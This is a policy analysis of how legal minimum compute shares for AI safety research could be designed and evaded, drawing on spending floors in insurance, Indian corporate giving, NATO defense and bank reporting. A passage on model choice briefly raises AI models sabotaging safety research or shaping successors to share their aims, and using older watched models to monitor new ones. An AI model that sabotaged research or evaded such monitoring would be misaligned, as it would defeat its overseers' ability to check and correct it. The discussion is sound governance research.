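Reserving a block of chips for safety researchers avoids most of these disputes. Other teams could use the chips when the researchers didn't need them, but would have to return them as soon as they did. The company would lose less this way than by leaving the chips idle, though only jobs that can stop at short notice are suitable for borrowed chips.

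Neither arrangement addresses the main complaint from OpenAI, that executives refused requests for additional compute. Dean and Larsen's log doesn't show when someone first asked for the compute, and it omits refused requests because they never become jobs. An auditor would need a separate record of requests, including the refusals and the reasons for them. Even then, researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking, so the auditor would also have to interview them.

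Publishing waiting times would be easier than enforcing parity. A company could report the median wait for safety jobs and for capability jobs, along with the longest tenth of waits, which would reveal whether a few projects were blocked. Exact times might show competitors when the company is running a large training job. Publishing only the ratio between the two groups' waits would reveal less, and an auditor could keep the full figures.

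### Weighting hours by quality

A regulator could give less credit for worse compute instead of requiring equal treatment. Dean and Larsen already propose counting "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" to combine different chips. Similarly, a job that the scheduler may interrupt could earn, say, 80% of the credit of a job that it may not interrupt.

If an interruptible hour is really worth 80% of an ordinary hour to safety researchers, the arrangement is good. The company can meet a 20,000-unit floor with 25,000 interruptible hours. If each of these costs it 30% as much as an ordinary hour, the total cost equals that of 7,500 ordinary hours. Safety research then gets the full value of the floor at 37.5% of the cost of supplying it with ordinary hours. A ban on low-priority compute would eliminate this saving.

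If the low-priority hours are really worth only 50%, the company will still supply nothing else, because they remain the cheapest way to earn credit. Safety research then gets 12,500 units' worth of compute while the accounts show 20,000. The right weight also varies by project. Interruptions barely affect an experiment of many short runs, but they may prevent one long run from ever finishing. A regulator could let the safety team veto low-priority hours, since the team's researchers know which projects can use them. The veto only works if the team's managers don't answer to the people who want the better chips.

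### When a weaker model is the right one

A rule could guarantee safety researchers access to the company's most capable internal model from the day capability researchers begin to use it. The case for this is strongest when the safety researchers are studying the model itself. A team that wants to know whether a new model deceives its users can't find out by testing last year's model.

The case for requiring the newest model is weaker when the model is doing the research. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule under which AI research could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, partly to delay the point at which AIs can sabotage research or shape the next model to share their aims. Sabotage would be especially harmful in safety research, so requiring the newest model there could make things worse. An older model that staff have watched for months may be better,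 particularly for monitoring a new one.

The group would still prefer to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from the nine-month limit, unless the exemption made the rule too complicated or easy to exploit. With the exemption, safety agents could be stronger than capability agents, the reverse of the abuse described earlier. This would give a company a reason to label capability work as safety work to use the better model on it. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing safety research only within the compute whose results the company must publish.

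Some experiments need a weak model. The Superalignment team's best-known result, published in December 2023, came from using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. Small models also suit routine work such as sorting millions of transcripts, where a stronger model would cost more and improve the results little.

An auditor can compare the model safety teams use with the one capability teams use for similar work, since a model's name alone doesn't show whether it was a good choice. There is no problem if both use a small model to sort transcripts, but if capability teams write experimental code with the newest model while safety teams use one from last year, the company should have to explain why. Dean and Larsen's log would record which model handled each internal request, so this comparison needs little new data. The simplest rule would guarantee safety researchers access to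 the strongest model and let them choose which model to use.

### How far the OpenAI case generalizes

OpenAI's pledge shows that a safety team may not get its promised compute even with a public number, a famous leader and an urgent purpose. This one case can't show how often companies break such promises. Reporters have more reason to investigate a team that collapses than one that receives its compute, so a kept pledge might have attracted little attention.

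The case is also a poor test of a legal floor. OpenAI faced no auditor or penalty, and it had never said how much it owed in any given year. A law could set yearly amounts, require audits and impose penalties. The sources' complaints suggest it would also have to cover refused requests and old hardware. One voluntary pledge is not enough to show whether companies would then comply in substance or find cheaper inputs that still count. Industries where the law has required a minimum share of spending for years provide better evidence.

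## Required spending shares in insurance, corporate giving and defense

American health insurers must spend a set share of their premiums on care, large Indian companies a share of their profits on social causes, and NATO governments a share of national income on defense. These percentage floors differ most in what happens when spending falls short.

| Who must spend | Floor | What counts | If the spender falls short |
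|---|---|---|---|
| US health insurers | 80% of premiums (85% for large employers' plans) | Medical claims and programs that improve care | It refunds the difference to customers |
| Large Indian companies | 2% of average profit over three years | A broad list of social causes | It must explain why or pay a fine |
| NATO governments | 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), rising to 5% by 2035 | Defense and, for part of the 5%, related projects | Other members apply political pressure |

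The records of spending floors in insurance, corporate giving and defense suggest four responses to look for in an AI developer under a floor: paying more for whatever counts toward it, relabeling existing work, treating the floor as a ceiling, and shrinking the base from which the percentage is calculated. They also give some evidence that floors raise spending.

### Whether spending rose

The US rule, which took effect in 2011 under the Affordable Care Act, sets a minimum for the medical loss ratio, roughly medical claims divided by premiums. The minimum is 80% for individual policies, so an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on care has to refund $1. Lawmakers wanted lower premiums, but *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that claims rose by nearly the full amount of insurers' earlier shortfall.

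In the 2018 draft of that paper, Cicala and colleagues analyze insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They count an insurer as affected if its average ratio over the five years before the rule was below the new minimum. They compare how affected and unaffected insurers changed once the rule applied, allowing for earlier trends. In the individual market, affected insurers' ratios rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, close to their earlier shortfall of about 8 points. Their claims costs rose by about 7% on average, and by 11% in 2013. Premiums may have dipped at first, but by 2013 the rule had no measurable effect on them.

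Other parts of the act took effect around the same time, and one of them might have sent sicker customers to the affected insurers. Cicala and colleagues calculate that even if these insurers had gained 20% more customers, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to explain the 7%. In another paper on the rule, Zhao cites official figures in which the average ratio for individual plans rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016. This longer record is less useful because new insurance exchanges opened in 2014 and changed the market.

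The refund probably mattered as much as the percentage. Before the act, 29 states already had some form of minimum ratio, but regulators tended to check insurers' forecasts instead of their actual spending. In states with a minimum of at least 75% for individual plans, more than 40% of coverage in 2010 was in plans below their state's minimum.

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above any of three size thresholds to spend 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social responsibility, or explain why they didn't. The threshold that usually matters is a net profit of 50 million rupees, about $770,000. *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) studies how companies responded.

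In the 2016 working paper, Dharmapala and Khanna follow nearly 4,000 companies from 2012 to 2015. When the rule took effect, the share of companies reporting any such spending rose by about 33 percentage points more among covered companies than among the rest. Better reporting may explain part of this difference, since most companies didn't have to disclose the spending before, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero.

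Better data exist for 55 of the 100 largest companies, which had to start reporting a year earlier. Their combined spending rose by 16%, from 30.6 billion rupees to 35.6 billion. The rule covered all of them, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the increase would have happened without it. Letting companies explain a shortfall also weakened the floor. Of 53 large companies with usable data, only about a third reached 2%. Nearly all the others gave reasons, such as the rule's novelty or the difficulty of finding worthy causes in time. An AI company could just as easily explain a shortfall by saying that it had run out of good safety experiments.

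NATO's guideline has the weakest enforcement and the least convincing record. Defense ministers agreed to the 2% figure in 2006, and heads of government adopted it in 2014 (NATO, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted three members that met it in 2014 and seven in 2022 (*What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, 2026). Between those years, spending by European members and Canada grew by 33% after inflation, or 3.6% a year. In the next three years, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it grew by 54%, or more than 15% a year.

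The guideline was 2% in both periods, so the invasion probably did far more than the guideline to raise spending. American pressure may also have helped. According to Euronews' *'NATO safer under Trump,' says Secretary General Mark Rutte* (2026), Rutte doubted that every member would have reached 2% by 2025 without the present US administration, though he had diplomatic reasons to give it generous credit.

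In 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defense by 2035 and to submit annual plans showing a credible path to the largest part of that target. OpenAI's four-year pledge had no similar year-by-year schedule.

### Paying more for what counts

If an insurer already spends less than the minimum share of premiums on claims, it must refund any further dollar it saves on them, and it still has to pay the staff who negotiated the saving. An insurer at the minimum may keep 20% of premiums for administration and profit, so it can keep more dollars only if premiums grow. If its claims rise from $80 to $88, it can raise premiums from $100 to $110 and keep $22 instead of $20, provided customers will pay.

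Cicala and colleagues show that a utility faces the same incentive when its regulator sets prices as a markup over costs. Their model predicts that an insurer under a binding minimum will try less hard to hold down costs, and that its total claims will rise. They estimate that affected insurers' administrative spending fell by roughly 13%, which is consistent with less bargaining with hospitals. That estimate is shaky because they had only one earlier year for comparison.

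The rise in claims is better documented than the other responses, but it may not be waste. Cicala and colleagues couldn't observe whether the extra money bought more care or the same care at higher prices. More care would correspond to more safety research, which is the purpose of a safety floor.

An AI developer at its floor likewise gains nothing when its safety researchers find a way to run an experiment on 100 chips instead of 1,000, because it must still use the other 900 for safety work. The researchers do gain, since they can run other safety experiments on the spare chips, whereas an insurer's savings go back to customers. Waste is therefore most likely where the safety team has more compute than it has ideas for using, or where managers choose the experiments and care only about reaching the required total.

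### Relabeling existing work

Insurers may count programs that improve patients' health, such as efforts to prevent hospital readmissions, and an insurer could try to describe ordinary administration that way. Cicala and colleagues found limited room for this. Most of the spending that counts is bills from doctors and hospitals, which are hard to invent, and the programs cost about 1% of premiums. The difference made by all the official adjustments to claims together was only 2 percentage points larger at insurers that would have owed refunds than at others, which is small next to an 8-point gap but not negligible.

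India's list is much looser. It includes education, health, the environment and the arts, but not spending in the normal course of business. After the rule took effect, covered companies became less likely to advertise, relative to other companies, though the effect isn't statistically significant among smaller companies. Some covered companies may have replaced advertising with charitable spending that earns similar goodwill. Dharmapala and Khanna can't tell whether companies changed what they did or only relabeled it.

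Investors, at least, didn't expect companies to comply just by relabeling their spending. When news of a compulsory version broke in August 2010, companies just above the profit threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their value relative to those just below it. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) puts the average drop at 4.1%.

NATO's definition of defense spending is detailed but still open to dispute. It includes military pensions and excludes civil defense. Police and coast guards count only in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad. ISDP's *Bang for the Buck?* (2026), a Swedish policy brief, notes that differences in how countries organize their public sectors still affect what the figures mean.

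The 2025 revision kept this definition for the first 3.5% of GDP and added a looser category, for up to 1.5%, that includes protecting infrastructure, civil preparedness and innovation. Cook and Fraser (2026), in *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*, describe it as money for roads, bridges and ports that help troops move faster. A government that was going to repair a bridge anyway can now try to count the repair toward the target. The Austrian institute oiip, in *NATO is safe, but for how long?*, sees room in this category for "political gaming and creative accounting".

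NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 members will reach 1.5% in 2026, nine years early, but that only five will reach 3.5%. Relabeling spending would produce this pattern, but so would the lower target. According to *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, NATO's official spending figures leave out progress on the looser 1.5% category, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

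To limit padding, NATO has also asked members since 2014 to devote 20% of defense spending to major equipment, so a government can't meet both targets with salaries and pensions alone. CSIS calculates that the average equipment share rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, though rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably explains much of the increase. A separate floor for safety research would limit padding in the same way.

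These cases offer no measurement of relabeling on a large scale. The main reason to expect it from AI developers is that safety research, like NATO's looser category, has no sharp boundary. AI compute, for example, is difficult to classify.

### Treating the floor as a ceiling

Of the 55 large Indian companies, 45 had spent less than 2% of profit before the rule took effect, and their average rose from 0.8% to 1.5%. The average for the other ten, which had already spent at least 2%, fell from 2.7% to 2.2%. In rupees, this cut offset about 40% of the increase by the 45.

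Ten companies over two years is weak evidence, and a company that has an unusually generous year often spends less the next, whatever the law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this pattern among the 45 lower spenders and didn't find it, because even those that had been above the median of 1% raised their spending. But the test left out the ten companies whose spending fell. Better evidence for the effect is the large spike that appeared at 2% in 2015, apparently with companies moving there from both above and below.

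Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generosity had been a way for companies to stand out. The public can notice a company that spends 4% while others spend nothing. Once every company spends 2%, that company might need to spend 8% to stand out as much, and may settle for 2% instead. Alternatively, the percentage in the law may have become the normal amount to spend.

Insurers and NATO governments also ended up near their floors, but mostly by moving up from below. Insurers already above the minimum changed much less than those below it. In March 2026, *European NATO defense spending rose by almost 20% in 2025* (Hallam, 2026) listed ten NATO members that had reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP. When NATO replaced planned spending with actual spending, three of the ten had missed 2%. Slovenia had spent only 1.57%, according to ICDS. An AI regulator that accepted planned compute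 budgets could likewise count companies as compliant when their actual spending falls short.

A floor doesn't stop a spender with strong reasons of its own from spending more. NATO expects Lithuania, which borders Russia, to spend 5.33% of GDP on core defense in 2026. Likewise, a developer that invests in safety because it fears its own models would probably spend more than a low floor requires, while one that invests partly for its reputation might spend only the minimum.

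The ceiling effect matters most when the floor is lower than what some developers already do. Anthropic, for example, devotes an estimated 6% of its research compute to safety. It could reduce that share under a 5% floor but would have to raise it under a 25% floor.

### Shrinking the base

An insurer can raise its medical loss ratio by lowering premiums, which shrinks the base as lawmakers wanted. Other reductions in the base are less useful. Insurers may deduct taxes and regulatory fees from premiums before calculating the ratio. The rule also exempts plans in which an employer pays claims itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan. An insurer could move business into such plans, much as an AI developer could license its models to a cloud provider. Cicala and colleagues don't test whether insurers did this.

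India provides a more direct test, because if companies had hidden profits to escape the rule, many should have reported profits just below 50 million rupees. Dharmapala and Khanna found no substantial bunching there. They point out that manipulating profits is expensive, and that averaging profits over three years reduces the benefit of reporting a single bad year. Their test covers only companies near the threshold, so it can't show whether larger ones reported lower profits to owe less.

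NATO's base, GDP, is the safest of the three because no government would shrink its economy to reduce its required defense spending. A legislature could similarly choose a base that an AI developer has strong reasons not to shrink. None of the three cases shows organizations deliberately shrinking the base on a large scale, so the argument for choosing an AI base this way rests mainly on theory.

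A rule's own definition can also shrink the base. India requires companies to spend 2% of their average profit over the previous three years. A company that made 100, 200 and 400 in those years owes 2% of 233, or 4.7. If it makes 800 this year, 4.7 is only 0.6% of its current profit. An AI floor based on past compute would likewise require less than its stated percentage of current compute while compute was doubling.

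The US rule now uses three years as well, but it combines claims and premiums from the same years. An insurer with equal premiums each year and ratios of 76%, 80% and 84% meets the 80% minimum over the period. The averaging therefore lets a year above the minimum offset a year below it, without lowering the obligation when the company grows.

### How AI developers differ

Prices make the insurance floor easier to police than an AI floor would be. If an insurer pays twice the usual rate for an X-ray, an official can compare the bill with other X-ray bills. Safety research has no market price, so an auditor would struggle to show that an experiment used ten times the compute it needed.

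Outsiders would also have less reason to complain about false claims of AI safety spending than about false claims of charitable giving. Dharmapala and Khanna note that if an Indian company claimed a donation it never made, the charity would probably object. The closest equivalent to the charity in AI is the developer's own safety staff, whose jobs may depend on the managers they would be reporting.

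An insurer also knows in advance that a hospital bill counts toward its required spending. Safety research has no fixed list of qualifying expenses, and writing one could lock in methods that stop being useful, much as prescribing a technique would.

The small number of frontier developers would make a floor's effect hard to measure. Cicala and colleagues had data on 184 insurers in the individual market alone, and Dharmapala and Khanna on thousands of companies. An AI rule might cover only five or ten developers and take effect for all of them on the same day. If safety effort then rose, researchers would struggle to separate the rule's effect from that of a frightening incident, as they do with NATO's guideline and the war in Ukraine. But auditors could examine every large project at ten developers, which would be impossible at thousands of companies.

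Spain endorsed NATO's 5% spending goal but said it could meet the alliance's security requirements for less, which turned a dispute about spending into one about results. CSIS reports that Spain obtained an exemption. An AI developer with a cheap and effective safety method could make the same argument, and a regulator that checked only percentages could not judge it.

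## Averaging periods: evidence from banking rules

Many large banks shrink the base of their percentages for a few days at a time to owe less, which insurers, Indian companies and NATO governments didn't clearly do. The banks do this because regulators measure some of their ratios on a single date. An AI floor could have the same problem, since "10% of compute" is not fully defined until the rule names the period it covers.

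Safety's share of a company's research compute can vary widely from week to week. It may be 3% during a large training run and 20% once the run ends. Whether the company meets a 10% floor then depends on the averaging window, the period over which the regulator calculates compliance. A short window keeps safety researchers steadily supplied with compute but may slow the training run. A long window lets the company schedule its chips efficiently, but also lets it postpone safety work.

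### Banks that shrink on reporting dates

A bank's leverage ratio is roughly its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, divided by its total assets. The Basel Committee (2018), which writes the international standard, says banks must keep this ratio at 3% or more "at all times". But banks only have to disclose the ratio as it stands at the end of each quarter, unless their own country requires more. A bank with $30 of capital and $1,050 of assets is below 3%, but it can report exactly 3% if it sheds $50 of assets for the last night of the quarter.

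A bank can shrink most quickly by borrowing less in the repo market, where banks raise cash against bonds, often overnight. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) studied confidential daily records of a large American repo market from 2008 to 2014. Non-US banks removed about $170 billion before each quarter-end, or 10% of the market, and brought much of it back within days. On the last day of the quarter, European banks' dealers borrowed $151 billion less than usual, a fall of about 18%. American banks' dealers borrowed $11 billion less, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

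American banks had to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, so they gained little by shrinking their balance sheets for a day. Munyan also found that lenders had not withdrawn their cash. Money market funds, which supply much of it, had nearly $20 billion left over at quarter-end that they couldn't invest.

Later studies found the same behavior, which regulators call window dressing, in other markets:

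| Study | What shrank | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics' *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017) | European banks' net lending to other dealers in the US | From $33 billion on a normal day to under $0.25 billion at quarter-end |
| Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* | Repos of 36 large euro-area banks, 2016–2021 | 12.5% at quarter-end, up to 25% at year-end |
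| Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* | Derivatives contracts of 70 global banks, 2010–2022 | About €30 trillion at year-end, or 3% to 5% of the world total |

The €30 trillion is the face value of the contracts, which is far larger than the money at risk. Naylor and colleagues attribute this amount, a little under half of the year-end fall, to one rule. The rule makes the most important banks hold extra capital according to a score that regulators calculate from year-end figures. Banks just below a threshold on the score shrank the most, although they had behaved like other banks before the rule took effect. An AI developer slightly short of its floor would likewise have the most to gain from good figures on the reporting day.

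Reporting dates don't explain all window dressing. Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues (2025) note in *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* that some of it appears to predate the leverage ratio and that it also happens at many month-ends. They suspect that different dealers are responding to different rules. But *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market* finds that regional differences in the new capital rules made European dealers' window dressing 80% stronger, so how regulators measure a ratio evidently matters a good deal.

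### Changing the window without changing the percentage

Until January 2017, Britain's largest banks could report leverage ratios from monthly averages, which gave them a reason to shrink their balance sheets at month-end. From then on, they had to use daily averages. Kotidis and van Horen (2018), in *Repo Market Functioning*, compared the four affected dealers with twelve others serving the same clients. The affected dealers accepted 27% less repo business after the change, while the others accepted 14% more.

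The required ratio stayed at 3%, but the new window made it harder to meet. A legislature could argue for months over whether an AI floor should be 10% or 15%, then lose more than that difference by leaving the averaging window to a later technical rule. In the British case, clients moved to dealers that the change didn't affect. An AI company that had to count every day might similarly move capability research to a partner outside the rule.

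AI companies could probably window-dress more easily than banks, because they would only have to reschedule work. Suppose a company gives safety 2% of its research compute, and the regulator checks only the last week of each quarter. The company can hold its safety jobs back for twelve weeks and run them all in the thirteenth. Safety then takes 26% of that week's compute, so the company passes a 25% floor without adding any compute for safety. Anthropic's 6% estimate also covers one week, but no rule gave Anthropic a reason to rearrange that week's work.

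An average over the whole period removes this trick, though it still allows work to be delayed until late in the period. American banks once had to hold a minimum amount of reserves (cash, or deposits at the central bank) on average over two weeks. *Banks' Reserve Management, Transaction Costs, and the Timing of Federal Reserve Intervention* (Bartolini, Bertola and Prati, 2000) examined daily figures from 1986 to 1998. Banks' reserves exceeded requirements by about 7% on the last day of the period and by less than 2% on the other days, even though the overnight interest rate was 0.18 percentage points higher that day.

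The paper's explanation is that banks wait because trading costs money and they don't know early in the period how much they will need. The central bank also supplied extra reserves on the last day, which made waiting easier. The Federal Reserve's *Reserves Administration Frequently Asked Questions* notes that required reserve ratios have been zero since March 2020, so this evidence is historical. Still, an AI company with no wish to cheat would have a similar reason to wait, because it won't know its total compute for the year until the year is nearly over.

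Bank regulators have been moving from measuring banks on single dates toward using averages. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to leverage ratio disclosure requirements* (2019) required banks to publish both quarter-end and daily-average figures for repos and similar transactions, so that anyone can compare the two. In October, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to curb window dressing in the score used to identify systemically important banks.

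The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in March 2026. The proposal would average daily values for items that banks can easily move, such as derivatives, and monthly values where the burden of collecting daily data would outweigh the benefit. Bank trade groups object in SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* that daily figures for derivatives would include temporary build-ups. As of December 1, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

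The same division would suit AI companies. Compute can move between projects within hours, and a log like the one Dean and Larsen propose would already record it, so daily averages would take little more work than monthly ones. Staff change teams more slowly, so a monthly headcount is probably enough.

### Adding up units or averaging percentages

A rule that covers a year can require 10% of the year's total compute, or it can require that the percentages for each part of the year average 10%. The two methods give the same result if compute is steady, but different results if it doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's scenario.

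Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute in the first half of the year and 200 in the second. The table shows the extreme ways to meet a 10% floor.

| Rule | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in each half | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% of the yearly total, as early as possible | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 10% of the yearly total, as late as possible | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Average of the two percentages, as early as possible | 20 | 0 | 20 |
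| Average of the two percentages, as late as possible | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Averaging the two half-year percentages lets the company do a third less safety work than the total rule requires. The company can put 20% of the first half's compute into safety and none of the second half's, for an average of 10%. If the rule averages twelve monthly percentages instead, the company could give safety all of January's compute and a fifth of February's, then stop for the year, having done only half of what the total rule requires.

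One advantage of the averaging rule is that it discourages delay, because a unit in the first half counts twice as much as a unit in the second. Suppose the company could earn 50% more from a unit in the first half because chips were scarce then. Under the total rule, it would postpone all 30 units. Under the averaging rule, it would do 20 units early, since waiting would mean doing 40.

Early work is also worth more in Gan's simulations, where learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the number of units. If so, using 20% of a small stock produces as much learning as using 20% of a large one, and the loss under the averaging rule is smaller than the table suggests. But nobody has measured whether safety research works this way, and the rule allows safety work to stop just as the company's models become most capable. A separate floor for each half avoids both problems.

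### Safety work during a training run

A developer with steady research compute of 100 units a week is enough to show how the window interacts with a training run. It trains a model in weeks 8 to 19, tests it until the end of week 23, and then releases it. Under a 10% floor, it could do as little safety work as this:

| Averaging window | During training (weeks 8–19) | From the start of training to release (weeks 8–23) |
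|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the last week in each quarter | 10 | 10 |
| Every week | 120 | 160 |
| Calendar quarter | 0 | 0 |
| Any 13 weeks in a row | 30 | 130 |
| Rolling year (any 52 weeks in a row) | 0 | 0 |
| Start of training to release | 0 | 160 |

The calendar quarter works badly because the company can do the first quarter's safety work before training starts and the second quarter's after release. A company that does its safety work at the start of one quarter and the end of the next can go about 23 weeks without doing any. If the regulator instead checks every run of 13 weeks, the longest possible gap is about 12 weeks. A rolling year also has no fixed boundaries for a company to exploit, but it is so long that the gap can still reach 47 weeks.

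Only the weekly floor fully protects safety work during training. Researchers could use the protected compute to study saved copies of the unfinished model and warn the company if the model was developing a dangerous ability. The burden on the company may be modest. If the training run would otherwise use 95 units of compute a week, reserving 10 for safety cuts that to 90 and makes the run about five days longer. The burden is greater if the company has to interrupt the run to free the chips, so it should reserve them before the run begins.

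A window that closes at release ensures that the safety work is done before customers use the model, but the company can still leave all of it to the four weeks of testing. That is too late if training is itself dangerous, or if staff and agents start using the model inside the company before release. The window also gives the company a reason to hurry the release, because each week of delay adds 10 units to the amount of work required. The rule could avoid this by setting the amount as a fraction of the compute used to train the model, which doesn't grow during testing.

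Companies could also dispute when a model's development starts and ends. They may train several models at once, or update one every few weeks without calling any version a release. A model that a company keeps for its own use never reaches the deadline.

Requiring both 5% every week and 10% over the whole period from the start of training to release would cover most of these gaps. In the example, the company would do at least 60 units during training and at least 160 by release. The weekly requirement would fix the timing of 80 of the 160 units, and the company could choose when to do the other 80. The weekly requirement would still apply to a company that never released anything.

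### Surpluses, debts and make-up work

Under a 10% floor with strict windows, a company that spends 12% of its compute on safety in one period and 8% in the next violates the rule, even though, if its total compute is steady, it does as much as a company that spends 10% in both. A rule can soften this by letting companies carry a surplus forward. This would also weaken the tendency to treat the floor as a ceiling, because companies would get credit for extra work.

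The surplus should be measured in units, not percentage points. In the example with growing compute, a company that does 20 units in the first half has a surplus of 10 units, which covers half of the 20 it owes in the second. If the surplus were measured in percentage points, it would be 10 points and would cover the whole second half, so the company would do only 20 units all year. Even a surplus in units needs an expiry date and a limit. Otherwise a company could save up credits over two quiet years and then do no safety work while it trained its most dangerous model.

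Borrowing lets a company do less now in return for more later, and fast growth shrinks that later work as a share of its compute. If compute doubles every six months, a debt of 10 units that is 10% of the company's compute in the first half of the year is 5% in the second half and 2.5% in the half after that. The debt would have to double every six months to stay equally burdensome. OpenAI's pledge named no yearly amounts, and on one reading it allowed the company to leave most of the pledged compute until the fourth year without adding any to make up for the delay.

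A rule can allow small misses without recording them as debts. The Federal Reserve's *Reserve Requirements of Depository Institutions* (2012) introduced a penalty-free band around each bank's required balance, and a bank satisfied the requirement if its average reached the bottom of the band. An AI rule could allow a shortfall of half a percentage point, which would cover broken chips or a training run that finished two days late. Companies would probably aim for the bottom of the band, so a legislature that wanted 10% would have to set the floor at 10.5%.

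For a larger shortfall, a regulator can impose a make-up duty, which requires the company to do the missing work later, perhaps with a penalty added. This works well for reserves, because a dollar held on Wednesday counts as much toward the average as one held on Tuesday. Delay reduces the value of some kinds of safety work more than others, however. General research on how models work may be nearly as useful six months late, but testing whether a particular model deceives its users is much less useful once millions of people have relied on it, and almost useless after the company has replaced it. The company would still have to make up the hours, and might do so with whatever experiments were cheapest.

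The rule could therefore forbid companies to carry a debt past the event that the work was meant to inform. A developer that owed 100 units of testing would have to finish them before releasing the model, or before giving its research agents access if it planned to keep the model internal. The company could still fall behind during training, but it would lose revenue or research time because of the delay, and it would notice that loss sooner than a fine.

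## Absolute minimums: evidence on fixed costs and company size

Under an absolute minimum of 20,000 units, a company knows on January 1 how much safety work it must do that year, however much compute it uses. The inspector has to check only that work. Disputes over idle chips or cloud partners don't change the requirement, though the company can still argue about what counts as safety work.

### Work that costs the same at any size

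Some safety work costs about the same whatever the size of the company doing it. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, takes a certain number of questions, trial runs and expert graders. These numbers depend on the test and the model, and hardly on how many chips the developer owns.

Suppose a full set of such tests takes 10,000 units a year, and a company also needs general safety research equal to 5% of its research compute. The three invented developers would then need the amounts in the second column.

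| Research compute | Safety effort needed | 10% floor | Minimum of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 (6%) | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 11,000 (55%) | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The 10% floor is too high for the largest developer, and for the smallest it covers only a fifth of the cost of one set of tests. The absolute minimum is too low for the largest and too high for the smallest. Which error is worse depends on how much of the cost is fixed, and the 10,000 and 5% used here are guesses. Financial regulation is a better-measured example.

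### Audits of small listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate. An outside auditor must also check that assessment. The best-known exemption from the auditor's check covers companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million.

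Small companies pay much more for audits relative to their size. Figures from a 2006 government report, reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, put audit fees at 1.14% of revenue for the smallest group of companies and 0.13% for those above $1 billion. Those fees cover the whole audit, but *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) used survey data on section 404 alone and found that a 1% larger float goes with a 0.456% higher cost. A company with ten times the float therefore pays about 2.9 times as much. This standard example of a fixed cost is thus only partly fixed, since an entirely fixed cost would stay the same and a proportional one would be ten times as high.

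Ewens and colleagues also estimated how much companies would give up to avoid the rule. They found that companies' floats clustered just below $75 million in 2003–2007, but not in the years before the threshold existed. The largest company that still found it worthwhile to shrink its float would otherwise have had one of about $95 million. From the cost of the extra debt that company took on to shrink its float, they infer that section 404 and the earlier filing deadlines that came with it cost such a company about $122,000 a year, after subtracting any benefits. The companies that shrank their floats did not cut investment.

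Weber and Yang (2016) found the same response in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*. Among companies below the threshold that raised outside money, the chance of issuing stock instead of debt fell by 19 percentage points relative to a control group. An AI developer near a size threshold might similarly change how it rents chips or books revenue without changing its research.

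The rule did hurt small companies that had to comply. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the law's delay for companies below $75 million and found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but reduced small companies' market value on balance. Still, Columbia Business School's summary of the final version of Ewens and colleagues' study attributes only about 7.3% of the decline in companies going public to regulatory costs. That offers little reassurance about an AI minimum without exemptions, because many of the smallest companies never had to pay for the auditor's check.

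Exempting smaller companies may have made their accounts less reliable. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct published accounts. Of the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. The sample isn't representative, and the broader figures are mixed. In 2014–2016, companies below the float threshold made major corrections about as often as medium-sized companies that weren't exempt. Recently listed companies with a separate exemption made major corrections more often, at 4% a year.

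### French companies with 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these duties from tax records covering all French companies from 1995 to 2007.

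The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases. In French manufacturing, the curve spikes at 49 employees, drops sharply at 50, and continues at a lower level among much larger companies. About 12% of companies with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47.

Garicano and colleagues infer from this curve that the duties work like a 2.3% tax on labor at every company above the threshold. They estimate the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. A purely fixed cost would mainly deter companies near 50 employees, but there is also a shortage of larger companies, which suggests that the cost grows with each worker. The estimated fixed part is slightly negative. The study is therefore better evidence about size thresholds than about fixed sums.

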